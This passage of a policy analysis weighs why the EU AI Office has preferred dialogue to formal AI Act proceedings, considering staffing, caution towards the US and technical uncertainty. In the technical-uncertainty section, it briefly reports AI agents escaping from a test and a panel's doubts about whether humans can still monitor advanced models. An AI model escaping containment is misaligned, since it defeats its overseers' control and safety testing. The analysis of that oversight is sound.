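In September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that staffing and budget constraints had hampered enforcement of the AI Act, and that the Office was still building the technical know-how it needed, according to Uuk. A short-staffed regulator would look for problems that many companies share, because it can then ask them all the same questions. *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported an expectation that the Office would begin with such widespread issues, and the August letters fit this pattern.

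The DSA team had a larger staff, as Lawfare notes, which may partly explain how it opened six cases in nine months. But dialogues don't obviously take less staff time than formal action. A specialist has to read each provider's reports and discuss them in detail, while a lawyer can formally request a missing document in very little time. Limited staff may better explain which problems the Office takes up than why it prefers dialogue. If the Office fills its new posts in 2027 and still opens very few cases, staffing was not the main constraint.

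#### Caution towards the United States

The platform cases give good reason to suspect this, because trade tensions appear to have delayed the fine on X. The politics of AI are at least as sensitive. Donald Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", and Virkkunen has acknowledged that Washington opposes international regulation. The *New York Times* found that von der Leyen and the other commissioners had not yet decided whether to tighten AI regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm.

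The Commission has, however, spoken publicly about American companies. It threatened a recall at a press briefing about OpenAI, and Virkkunen publicly confirmed the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Von der Leyen publicly supported slowing the most advanced models, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Commission would probably have said less if it mainly wanted to avoid a quarrel, but it may still be more willing to talk than to impose a fine.

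The Commission sent its questions in October and needed time to read the answers, so a purely technical process could lead it to open proceedings in December or January. If it does, some will conclude, perhaps wrongly, that it waited for the US elections in November. Uuk notes that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that the *Financial Times* reported that the EU hoped a weakened Trump would make a global AI agreement more likely.

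Knowing where a case gets stuck would be more informative. If a finished draft waits for months in Virkkunen's cabinet or among the commissioners, politics is the likely reason. If the AI Office takes months to write the draft, the reason is more likely to be a shortage of staff or technical difficulty. A quick case against Mistral AI or one of the Chinese providers over a failing that the Commission tolerates in an American company would also be strong evidence of caution.

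#### Technical and legal uncertainty

Some of the AI Office's questions are harder than those in the early X case. It has to judge whether a company should have foreseen that its agents would escape from a test, and whether the new safeguards will hold. The Scientific Panel's special meeting on 9 October dealt with whether humans can still monitor advanced models, which experts have no settled method for determining. The Commission also doesn't know whether a court will accept that the AI Act covers incidents during testing. These are good reasons for the regulator to ask questions for longer before it accuses anyone.

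This explanation fits OpenAI and Anthropic well but doesn't fit the simplest duties. The Office can easily check whether a summary of training data is missing, yet here too it preferred to write to the companies, and by early December it had announced no proceedings over a summary. Some of the companies may have published their summaries after receiving the letters, which would make a case against them pointless.

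If technical uncertainty is the main cause, the Office should move quickly on missing documents and slowly on risk assessments. If it is slow on both, caution or a settled preference for cooperation becomes a more likely explanation. Companies that still have no summary in the spring of 2027 will therefore be almost as useful as evidence as OpenAI and Anthropic, and outsiders can check them without access to the Commission's files.
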